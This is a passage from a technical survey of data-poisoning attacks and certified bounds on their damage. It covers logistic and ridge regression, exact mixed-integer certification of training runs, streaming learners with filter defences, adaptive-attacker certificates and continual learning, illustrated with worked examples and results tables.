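Comparing with zero weights also shows that the clean loss after training can't exceed (n + q) log 2, which directly limits the damage. This is the 2017 upper bound U at θ = 0, written as a total instead of an average per clean point. The paper's version subtracts a usually tiny amount for the loss that the poisoning points must keep.

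### The damage on eight data sets

Moreira Costa and colleagues first measured the damage using local optimisation, which can stop at a local maximum. They trained on 30% of each data set, tested on the rest and set λ = 1. For each of five random splits, they started the attack from five random positions and kept the best result. The table shows the average loss of test accuracy in percentage points.

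| Data set | Task | Clean training points | Features | Loss at ε = 5% | Loss at ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | breast cancer diagnosis | 205 | 9 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Smarket | direction of the S&P 500 | 375 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| fgl | type of glass | 64 | 9 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| College | type of university | 234 | 17 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| OJ | brand choice | 321 | 10 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Banknote | counterfeit detection | 412 | 4 | 13.2 | 28.7 |
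| Ionosphere | radar signals | 106 | 33 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Spambase | spam filtering | 1,380 | 57 | 26.0 | 26.7 |

The Smarket model is right only 51.2% of the time before the attack, so it has little accuracy to lose. On Spambase, nearly all the drop in accuracy happens at the smallest budget, and from 10% upwards the poisoned model's predictions are almost unrelated to the true labels. Over that range, the attack's objective still rises from about 908 to 998, while accuracy hardly changes. So even an attack that targets the clean loss can use most of its budget to make wrong predictions more confident.

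Most of these attacks took less than a second to compute, and the slowest took about a minute. Moreira Costa and colleagues suggest that results differ between data sets because the clean models differ in how confident they are and how easily their weights move, but they did not measure either. A fixed λ also penalises weights more strongly, relative to the average loss, on a small data set than on a large one, which makes the rows hard to compare.

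### An hour of global search

The global search used SCIP, an open-source solver, with a limit of one hour per problem. It covered both forms on one split of each data set, at four budgets and with two sets of variable ranges, for a total of 128 runs. SCIP did not prove any attack optimal.

The direct form produced no useful upper bounds. On Biopsy at a 5% budget, the best attack found has a clean loss of 45.6, but the direct form's upper bound was 3,017, or 662 with the tighter ranges. The zero-weight bound, which needs no search, is 149. With the conjugate form, SCIP brought the bound down to 73.8. The next table shows by what percentage the upper bounds exceed the clean loss of the best attack found. The direct form never improved on the zero-weight bound, so the zero-weight columns also describe the direct form.

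| Data set | Zero weights, ε = 5% | Conjugate form, ε = 5% | Zero weights, ε = 20% | Conjugate form, ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 227.1 | 62.0 | 116.4 | 70.3 |
| Smarket | 4.2 | 4.2 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| fgl | 39.2 | 9.0 | 39.2 | 27.8 |
| College | 66.4 | 23.1 | 42.2 | 27.2 |
| OJ | 55.3 | 19.9 | 41.0 | 31.6 |
| Banknote | 42.9 | 18.4 | 27.7 | 25.7 |
| Ionosphere | 45.6 | 18.3 | 30.4 | 23.5 |
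| Spambase | 10.0 | 6.0 | 14.9 | 12.4 |

A small gap between the best attack and the bound can result from a weak model rather than a good solver. On Smarket, a model with zero weights has a clean loss of 259.9, the best attack at 5% reaches 262.0, and the zero-weight bound is 273.1. The bound is close because the model's predictions were no better than chance before the attack.

The conjugate form was worse at finding attacks. With the tighter ranges, it found none in 8 of the 32 cases. The direct form always found one, with a clean loss within about 0.02 of the best from any method. Where both forms found attacks, the attacks' values were often almost identical. This suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from loose upper bounds rather than weak attacks, though both searches could have missed a better attack.

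Tightening the ranges hardly helped the conjugate form. The ranges for the clean points narrowed a great deal, but the form's only non-convex terms involve the poisoning points, whose ranges barely changed.

These bounds also fall slightly short of being proven. SCIP could not evaluate logarithms of numbers too close to zero, so Moreira Costa and colleagues kept every p at least 10⁻⁸ away from 0 and 1. This excludes attacks that leave the model extremely confident about some point. The tighter ranges also depend on uncertified numerical solutions.

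### Ridge and linear regression

Similar attacks on linear regression are also not proven optimal. Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues (2021), in *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, replace the learner's problem with its optimality conditions and choose the poisoning points either all at once or in batches. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, extend this to features that take exactly one of several categories, such as a house's neighbourhood. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, and the attacker maximises the model's MSE on the clean data.

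Gurobi could find the optimal attack only for one poisoning point and at most two numerical and two categorical features. For problems of realistic size, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues alternate between locally optimising the numerical features and switching the categorical features to the values that most increase the prediction error. On house prices with all features included, this raised the training MSE by 5 to 9% more than the earlier method did. On health-care data, the advantage was 1 to 4%.

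Guedes-Ayala and colleagues also put all the poisoning points into the training set at the start and then improve one batch at a time. In the earlier method, the model being attacked does not yet include the later batches. This change alone raised the MSE by 2 to 8% on house prices, but by less than 1% on the health-care data. They have no upper bound, so they cannot tell how far any of these attacks is from the best one.

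### What the earlier guarantees cover

Moreira Costa and colleagues distinguish their problem from those covered by earlier guarantees. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the combined loss, and their bound limits the test loss only if the approximations behind M hold. Suya and colleagues' theorem concerns convergence to a target model, not the highest clean loss achievable with a fixed budget.

The two-point result of Koh and colleagues does not apply here, because it allows fractional copies and may use less than the full budget, while this problem requires exactly q whole points with prescribed labels. If it did apply, the global search would be much smaller, with 2(d + 1) products instead of q(d + 1).

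A logistic version of the one-parameter example shows how the two objectives differ. It has 1,000 clean points at m = 1, 100 poisoning points that can be placed anywhere from −5 to 5, and λ = 1. Without poisoning, θ is about 4.7 and the total clean loss is 9.4. Placing every poisoning point at −5 lowers θ to 0.327 and raises the clean loss to 543.0, the most any attack can achieve. The combined loss, including the penalty, is 724.4. This is also the lowest value of U, so the 2017 duality gap is zero. But as an upper bound on the clean loss, 724.4 is a third too high, because 181.2 of it comes from the poisoning points.

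A perfect global search would return 543.0, but the model would still classify every clean point correctly because θ is positive. Exact maximisation of the clean loss removes one of the approximations, but a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean more classification errors.

The 2017 upper bound also applies to the eight data sets, since the clean loss is never above the combined loss. On these data sets, the worst poisoning point can be found from the signs of the weights alone, so minimising U, with the penalty included, is a convex problem with at most 58 weights. Moreira Costa and colleagues compare SCIP's bounds with U at zero weights but not with its minimum, so their results don't show how much of the improvement needed an hour of branch-and-bound.

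Their certificate is also narrower than the 2017 one because it fixes the labels of the poisoning points, while the 2017 certificate covers an attacker who chooses the labels. Since the points are interchangeable, covering every choice of labels would take q + 1 runs, one for each way of dividing the q points between the two classes.

### Certifying a complete training run

All these methods assume that the learner reaches the minimum of its loss. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) instead write the training run as one large optimisation problem, with an equation for each gradient step that links the old weights to the new ones. The problem is "mixed-integer" because some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. One such variable per training example records whether the attacker changed that example,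 and the sum of these variables may not exceed the attacker's budget. Others record whether an example has a positive hinge loss in a given step.

Another 0-or-1 variable for each test example records the predicted class, so the attacker can maximise the number of test errors directly. The attacker changes or replaces existing training examples instead of adding new ones. As in the search above, every feasible solution is a real attack and every dual bound is a valid certificate.

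The certificate covers only one run, with known starting weights and a fixed order of the data. If the learner shuffles the examples differently, the worst case may change. If the loss were strongly convex and the learner trained to the minimum, neither the starting weights nor the order would matter.

The formulation covers neural networks with several layers, but all the experiments use a single linear layer. The data sets are Iris with 80 training examples, Diabetes with 320, and Halfmoons, an artificial set with 100. Gurobi was limited to one hour and eight processor threads for each problem.

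On Halfmoons, the attacker flipped labels. The solver proved its attacks optimal for up to five flips, but for six or more it produced only an upper bound on the damage. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. A local search that Sosnin and colleagues added to the solver can try every combination for up to about four flips.

On Diabetes, where the task is to predict a number, the attacker could shift 50 of the labels by up to 0.5. The optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. An analysis of only the minimum of the loss would miss this kind of damage.

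On Iris, the attacker could replace 8 of the 80 examples with arbitrary ones. Tighter variable ranges lowered the upper bound faster but did little to strengthen the attack, while the local search found strong attacks quickly. Earlier methods, which approximate each training step, could not guarantee a single correct test prediction in any of these experiments.

Other mixed-integer certificates avoid simulating training. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* approximates a network by an SVM and replaces training with the SVM's optimality conditions. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same replacement for attacks on labels. Sosnin and colleagues note that the label certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

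### The certificates side by side

| | Steinhardt and colleagues | Moreira Costa and colleagues | Sosnin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | combined loss | clean training loss | a chosen measure, such as test errors |
| Attacker | adds points that pass a filter, with any labels | adds points with fixed labels | changes or replaces existing points |
| Learner | reaches the minimum of a convex loss | reaches the minimum of the penalised logistic loss | takes known gradient steps in a known order |
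| Computation | one search and one gradient step per round | an hour, with no optimum proved | an hour, with optima proved for up to five label flips |
| Largest training set | 25,000 reviews, 89,527 words | 1,380 e-mails, 57 features | 320 patients, 10 features |

A larger budget also affects the certificates differently. In the 2017 method, each extra poisoning point is another round of online learning, so the bound on the average regret shrinks. In the logistic regression problem, each extra point adds d + 1 non-convex products, and the conjugate form's gap was wider at a 20% budget than at 5% on all eight data sets.

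## Learners that train on a stream of data

In the 2017 attack, only the attacker uses online learning, to choose the poisoned points. The victim trains once on the whole data set, so the order of the points makes no difference. Some systems, which might include malware detectors, instead update their model after every new example. The order then affects what the model learns, and an attacker who can see the current model can choose the next point in response to it.

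### How one point moves the model

A streaming victim runs online gradient descent on the real data, with one step per point:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ)

With the hinge loss, a training point adds ηyx to the model's weights if its loss is positive and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

In the one-parameter example, every clean point has m = yx = 1 and the filter admits any m from −5 to 5. With η = 0.1, a clean point raises θ by 0.1 if θ is below 1, and a poisoning point at m = −5 lowers θ by 0.5 if θ is above −0.2. Suppose 100 clean points arrive, followed by three poisoning points.

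| Points | θ before | Loss per point | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean, 1 to 10 | 0 | 1 falling to 0.1 | 1 |
| clean, 11 to 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| first poisoning point | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| second poisoning point | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| third poisoning point | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

A poisoning budget of 3% is enough to make the final model misclassify every clean point. A victim that trained once on the same 103 points would end at θ = 1 and make no errors. An attacker would need a budget above 20% to change that.

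If the three poisoning points come first, only one of them has any effect. It moves θ to −0.5, where the other two have zero loss, and the clean points then raise θ to 1 within 15 steps. If the stream continues after a late attack, six more clean points raise θ from −0.5 to 0.1, which makes the predictions correct again. An attacker who wants a bad final model should therefore put the poisoning points at the end of the stream, but causing errors throughout requires adding them continually.

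### Why low regret does not protect the victim

The victim in the table has a total loss of 16, of which 5.5 comes from clean points and 10.5 from poisoning points. The best fixed model for the whole stream, θ = 1, has a total loss of 18. The victim's regret is therefore −2, but its final model gets everything wrong. Regret sums the losses over all rounds, so low regret does not guarantee that the final model is good.

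Low regret doesn't guarantee a low clean loss during the stream either, because regret is measured against the model that does best on clean and poisoning points together. With 30 poisoning points at m = −5 for every 100 clean ones, that model is θ = −0.2. A victim that used θ = −0.2 throughout would have zero regret and misclassify every clean point.

There is a weaker guarantee. Take any fixed model u and move the poisoning points' losses to the other side of the definition of regret. Since losses are never negative, the victim's average loss on the clean points is at most

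clean loss of u + Regret/n + ε · (average loss of u on the poisoning points).

For u = 1 in the example, the clean loss is 0 and the loss on a point at m = −5 is 6. A 3% budget therefore adds at most 0.18 to the average clean loss over the stream, apart from regret. At 30% the limit is 1.8, which is high enough to allow an error on every clean point. A filter helps by limiting a good model's loss on any point that gets through.

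### Four defences from 2019

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) considers two attackers against logistic regression trained this way. The "semi-online" attacker knows the whole clean stream, can insert points anywhere and cares only about the final model. The "fully online" attacker sees only the data that has arrived so far, can add points only at preset positions, and wants a high loss on the clean points throughout.

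The logistic loss gives the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η yx/(1 + exp(y⟨θₜ, x⟩)),

so every accepted point, clean or poisoned, moves the model some distance in the direction of yx. For a semi-online attacker with a target model, the question is which vectors yx the filter allows.

Poisoning is fast if the filter allows arbitrarily short vectors that point from the current model to the target. Each poisoning point can remove at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the number of points grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants. Poisoning is impossible if every allowed vector lies in a convex set that contains no vector in the direction from the starting model to the target, because no sum of positive multiples of the allowed vectors can point in that direction.

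| Defence | Poisoning is fast if | No attack reaches the target if |
|---|---|---|
| limit on the norm of x | always | never |
| an annotator labels the attacker's inputs | the labels allow short vectors towards the target | the labels rule out the target's direction |
| sphere filter | the sphere around either class centre contains the origin | both spheres only allow moves away from the target |
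| slab filter | either class's slab contains the origin | both slabs only allow moves away from the target |

The toy spam filter has its class centres at (3, 0) and (0, 3). The attacker wants to reverse it, so that "meeting" signals spam and "free" signals legitimate mail. With the sphere filter, the attack is impossible up to a radius of about 2.12 and fast above 3. With the slab filter, it is impossible up to s = 9 and fast above that. At s = 4, every message that passes the slab filter, with either label, raises the weight of "free" relative to that of "meeting".

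Between the two regimes, the outcome depends on details such as which inputs the attacker may use. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model starts at θ = 0.5, the attacker's target is θ = 1, and η = 1. An attacker who may use any input up to 10 needs only one point, x ≈ 1.63. If the only allowed input is 10, the model already classifies it so confidently that each step is tiny, and the attacker needs at least 8 points. If the only allowed input is 20, the attacker needs at least 551. If it is 2.5, the first step overshoots to about 1.06, and the attacker can never hit the target exactly.

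### Tests on real streams

In the semi-online experiments, the target was the exact reverse of the model learned from clean data, and the attacker put all the poisoning points at the end of the stream. The attacker added 80 points after 400 clean ones for a breast cancer data set, 100 after 8,000 for two image sets, and 200 after 10,000 for IMDB reviews that a neural network had condensed to 100 features. Wang and colleagues did not test the annotator defence because they had no suitable way to label the attacker's inputs.

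With loose filters, three attacks designed for streams usually brought the model close to the target. An attack by Koh and colleagues, designed for victims that train once, was ineffective even with the best of 100 random orders of its points. The slab filter was the strongest defence. According to the theory, it could keep the model from reaching the target while retaining 70 to 80% of the clean points.

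An attacker who cannot reach one target might still do damage by aiming for another. But one of the attacks maximised the loss on clean validation data instead of aiming for the target, and test error still stayed low wherever the theory predicted that the target could not be reached. A more serious limitation is that the filters' centres were computed from clean data that the attacker could not alter. When Steinhardt and colleagues let poisoning points influence the centres, the same two filters failed badly on MNIST-1-7.

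The fully online attacker's success depends on whether poisoning points damage the model faster than clean points repair it. Wang and colleagues prove this with two extreme cases. In both, η = 1, the norm limit is 1, and there is one poisoning point for every ten clean ones.

In the first case, the input is a single number, 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. A poisoning point can push θ at most 0.5 below zero, and a clean point then raises it by at least 0.5. Each poisoning point therefore causes at most one error, so the attacker can make the model misclassify at most about 10% of the clean points.

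The second case has 10,000 features, and each clean point has only one nonzero feature. The attacker spreads each poisoning point over 1,000 features whose weights are not yet negative. Such a point lowers the sum of the weights by at least 15.8, while ten clean points raise it by at most 5.2. With probability above 99%, the model gets at least half of the first million clean points wrong.

The experiments followed the same pattern. When attackers supplied 10% of the stream, the learner's error rate was lowest on the breast cancer data (9 features) and highest on IMDB. With weak filters on IMDB, the attack caused more than one error per poisoned point on average. Filters usually worked best when they kept 70% or 90% of the clean points, because stricter ones also slowed learning.

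### Certificates against attackers who adapt

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) compute upper bounds on the damage that hold even for attackers who react to the model as it learns. They measure damage as the average loss on clean data over an unlimited run. Each new point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability p and from the clean source otherwise. The attacker sees the current model and its whole history and may pick any point from a fixed set.

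To get a bound, choose any function V that assigns a number to each model. Let B be the largest possible value of

ℓ(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ)

over all models θ and all allowed poisoning points. Here ℓ(θ) is the loss the attacker wants to raise, θ′ is the model after the next update, and E is the average over who supplies the next point and which clean point might arrive. The attacker's long-run average loss is then at most B. To see why, add up the inequality ℓ(θ) ≤ B + V(θ) − E[V(θ′)] over T rounds. The values of V cancel except for the first and last, and dividing by T makes those vanish, provided that the expected value of V stays bounded. The regret bound rests on the same cancellation, with the squared distance to u in the role of V.

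Every V gives a valid bound, but most of these bounds are loose. Bose and colleagues search for V among quadratic functions, which makes the problem convex in the cases they study.

Suppose the clean data are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner estimates the mean. After each number z, it updates its estimate θ to 0.9θ + 0.1z, and its loss is θ². The attacker supplies 5% of the numbers, each between −2 and 2.

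| Attacker's choice | Long-run average loss |
|---|---|
| no attack | 0.053 |
| always 2 | 0.070 |
| 2 when θ is positive, −2 when it is negative | about 0.08 |
| upper bound from the best quadratic V | 0.089 |

The attack is stronger when it reacts to the current estimate, because each poisoned number then pushes the estimate further from zero. The bound holds for every attacker, and it isn't far above what this simple reactive attack achieves.

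Bose and colleagues also tried a defence for mean estimation that adds random noise to each update. They chose the shape of the noise using 10 Gaussian distributions in 20 dimensions and tested it on 50 others, where they report a much lower error than without the defence. Their theorem does not explain this improvement, because noise enters the bound only through a term that cannot be negative, so the bound is lowest with no noise.

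For classification, the learner uses the hinge loss with a penalty (σ/2)‖θ‖², which keeps the norm of θ at or below 1/σ. Each update depends on whether a point's hinge loss is positive, so the bound involves a binary variable for each clean point. The bound may be loose because the method lets these variables take any value between 0 and 1 and relaxes their products with the weights, much as SCIP does in the search for attacks on logistic regression.

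Bose and colleagues ran tests on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, reduced to 30 features, with 1 to 5% of the stream poisoned. They chose the step size and σ by weighing ordinary loss against the certificate on other pairs of classes. For example, they used classes 4 and 9 to choose the settings before testing on 1 and 7. Attacks that flipped labels or moved points by gradient ascent never raised the loss above the certificate, as the theory requires.

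Bose and colleagues repeated this with a linear model that predicts how people rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and correctness. Badly chosen settings led to both higher certificates and more damaging attacks. However, they chose the "no defence" settings in these comparisons arbitrarily, so the results show that the settings matter but not how much the method improves on ordinary tuning. The certificate also limits only the long-run average harm, so an attacker who needs the model to fail on one particular day could do more harm that day than the average suggests.

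### Attacks that a continual learner can and cannot withstand

A continual learner receives whole data sets, called tasks, one after another. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study learners that fit each new task with a penalty for moving away from the previous model. They ask when the error still goes to zero as the number of tasks T grows.

| Tasks attacked | Size of each attack | Average shift in the data | Convergence |
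|---|---|---|---|
| a fixed share | limited | yes | not guaranteed |
| a fixed share | variance grows at least as fast as T | yes or no | not guaranteed |
| a fixed number | unlimited | yes or no | guaranteed with detection |
| a fixed share | limited | no | guaranteed |

The negative results come from an example with one parameter. If eₜ is the model's error after task t, then

eₜ = cₜeₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ)(noise + attack),

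where a stronger penalty brings cₜ closer to 1. Suppose the attacker shifts every task by the same amount Δ. If the learner gradually forgets its starting point, its expected error tends to Δ. With cₜ = 0.9 and no initial error, it reaches 99.5% of Δ after 50 tasks. If the learner doesn't forget its starting point, it keeps part of its initial error even without an attack. Regret is no help here, because the best fixed model for the poisoned stream is also wrong by Δ.

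If the attacks are random with mean zero, averaging over T tasks divides their variance by T. For large T, this makes the averaged attack small if the variance is bounded, but not if it grows in proportion to T.

Both negative proofs assume the attacker can poison every task, in which case no learner could tell a constant shift from the truth. The proofs do not show what share of the tasks an attacker needs to poison, and a learner might well withstand shifts in a small minority of them.

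When the attacker can poison only a fixed number of tasks, the learner can try to detect which ones. A sudden jump in the model may come from a poisoned task or from a clean one that corrects earlier damage. Hu and Duan therefore combine the last two updates so that the earlier state of the model cancels. In the one-parameter case with constant c, the latest update minus c times the previous one equals (1 − c) times the difference between the disturbances in the two tasks. If the result is too large, the learner discards both updates. Two consecutive tasks with the same shift would give no signal, so the learner can detect a run of such tasks only where it begins or ends.

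For linear regression with poisoned labels, Hu and Duan prove that the squared error with this defence shrinks in proportion to K²/T, where K is the number of attacked tasks and T is the total number of tasks. If K doubles, T must therefore quadruple to keep the same bound. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, they split the images into 100 tasks and poisoned 10. The defence detected all 10, and accuracy stayed close to that of a run without an attack. But the attack made a large change, adding 10 to each of the 768 input features, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who tries to stay below the detection threshold.

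Discarding suspicious tasks doesn't help if the attacker adds zero-mean noise to every task. Against this attack, Hu and Duan adjust the penalty to make the model less sensitive in the directions where noise does the most harm. On CIFAR-100, their method learned faster under attack than two standard methods: EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and iCaRL, which stores old examples and trains on them again. iCaRL did better than EWC when a few tasks had large shifts, because its stored clean examples kept the model from drifting. It did worse than EWC under constant noise, because it has no penalty limiting how far each poisoned task can move the model.
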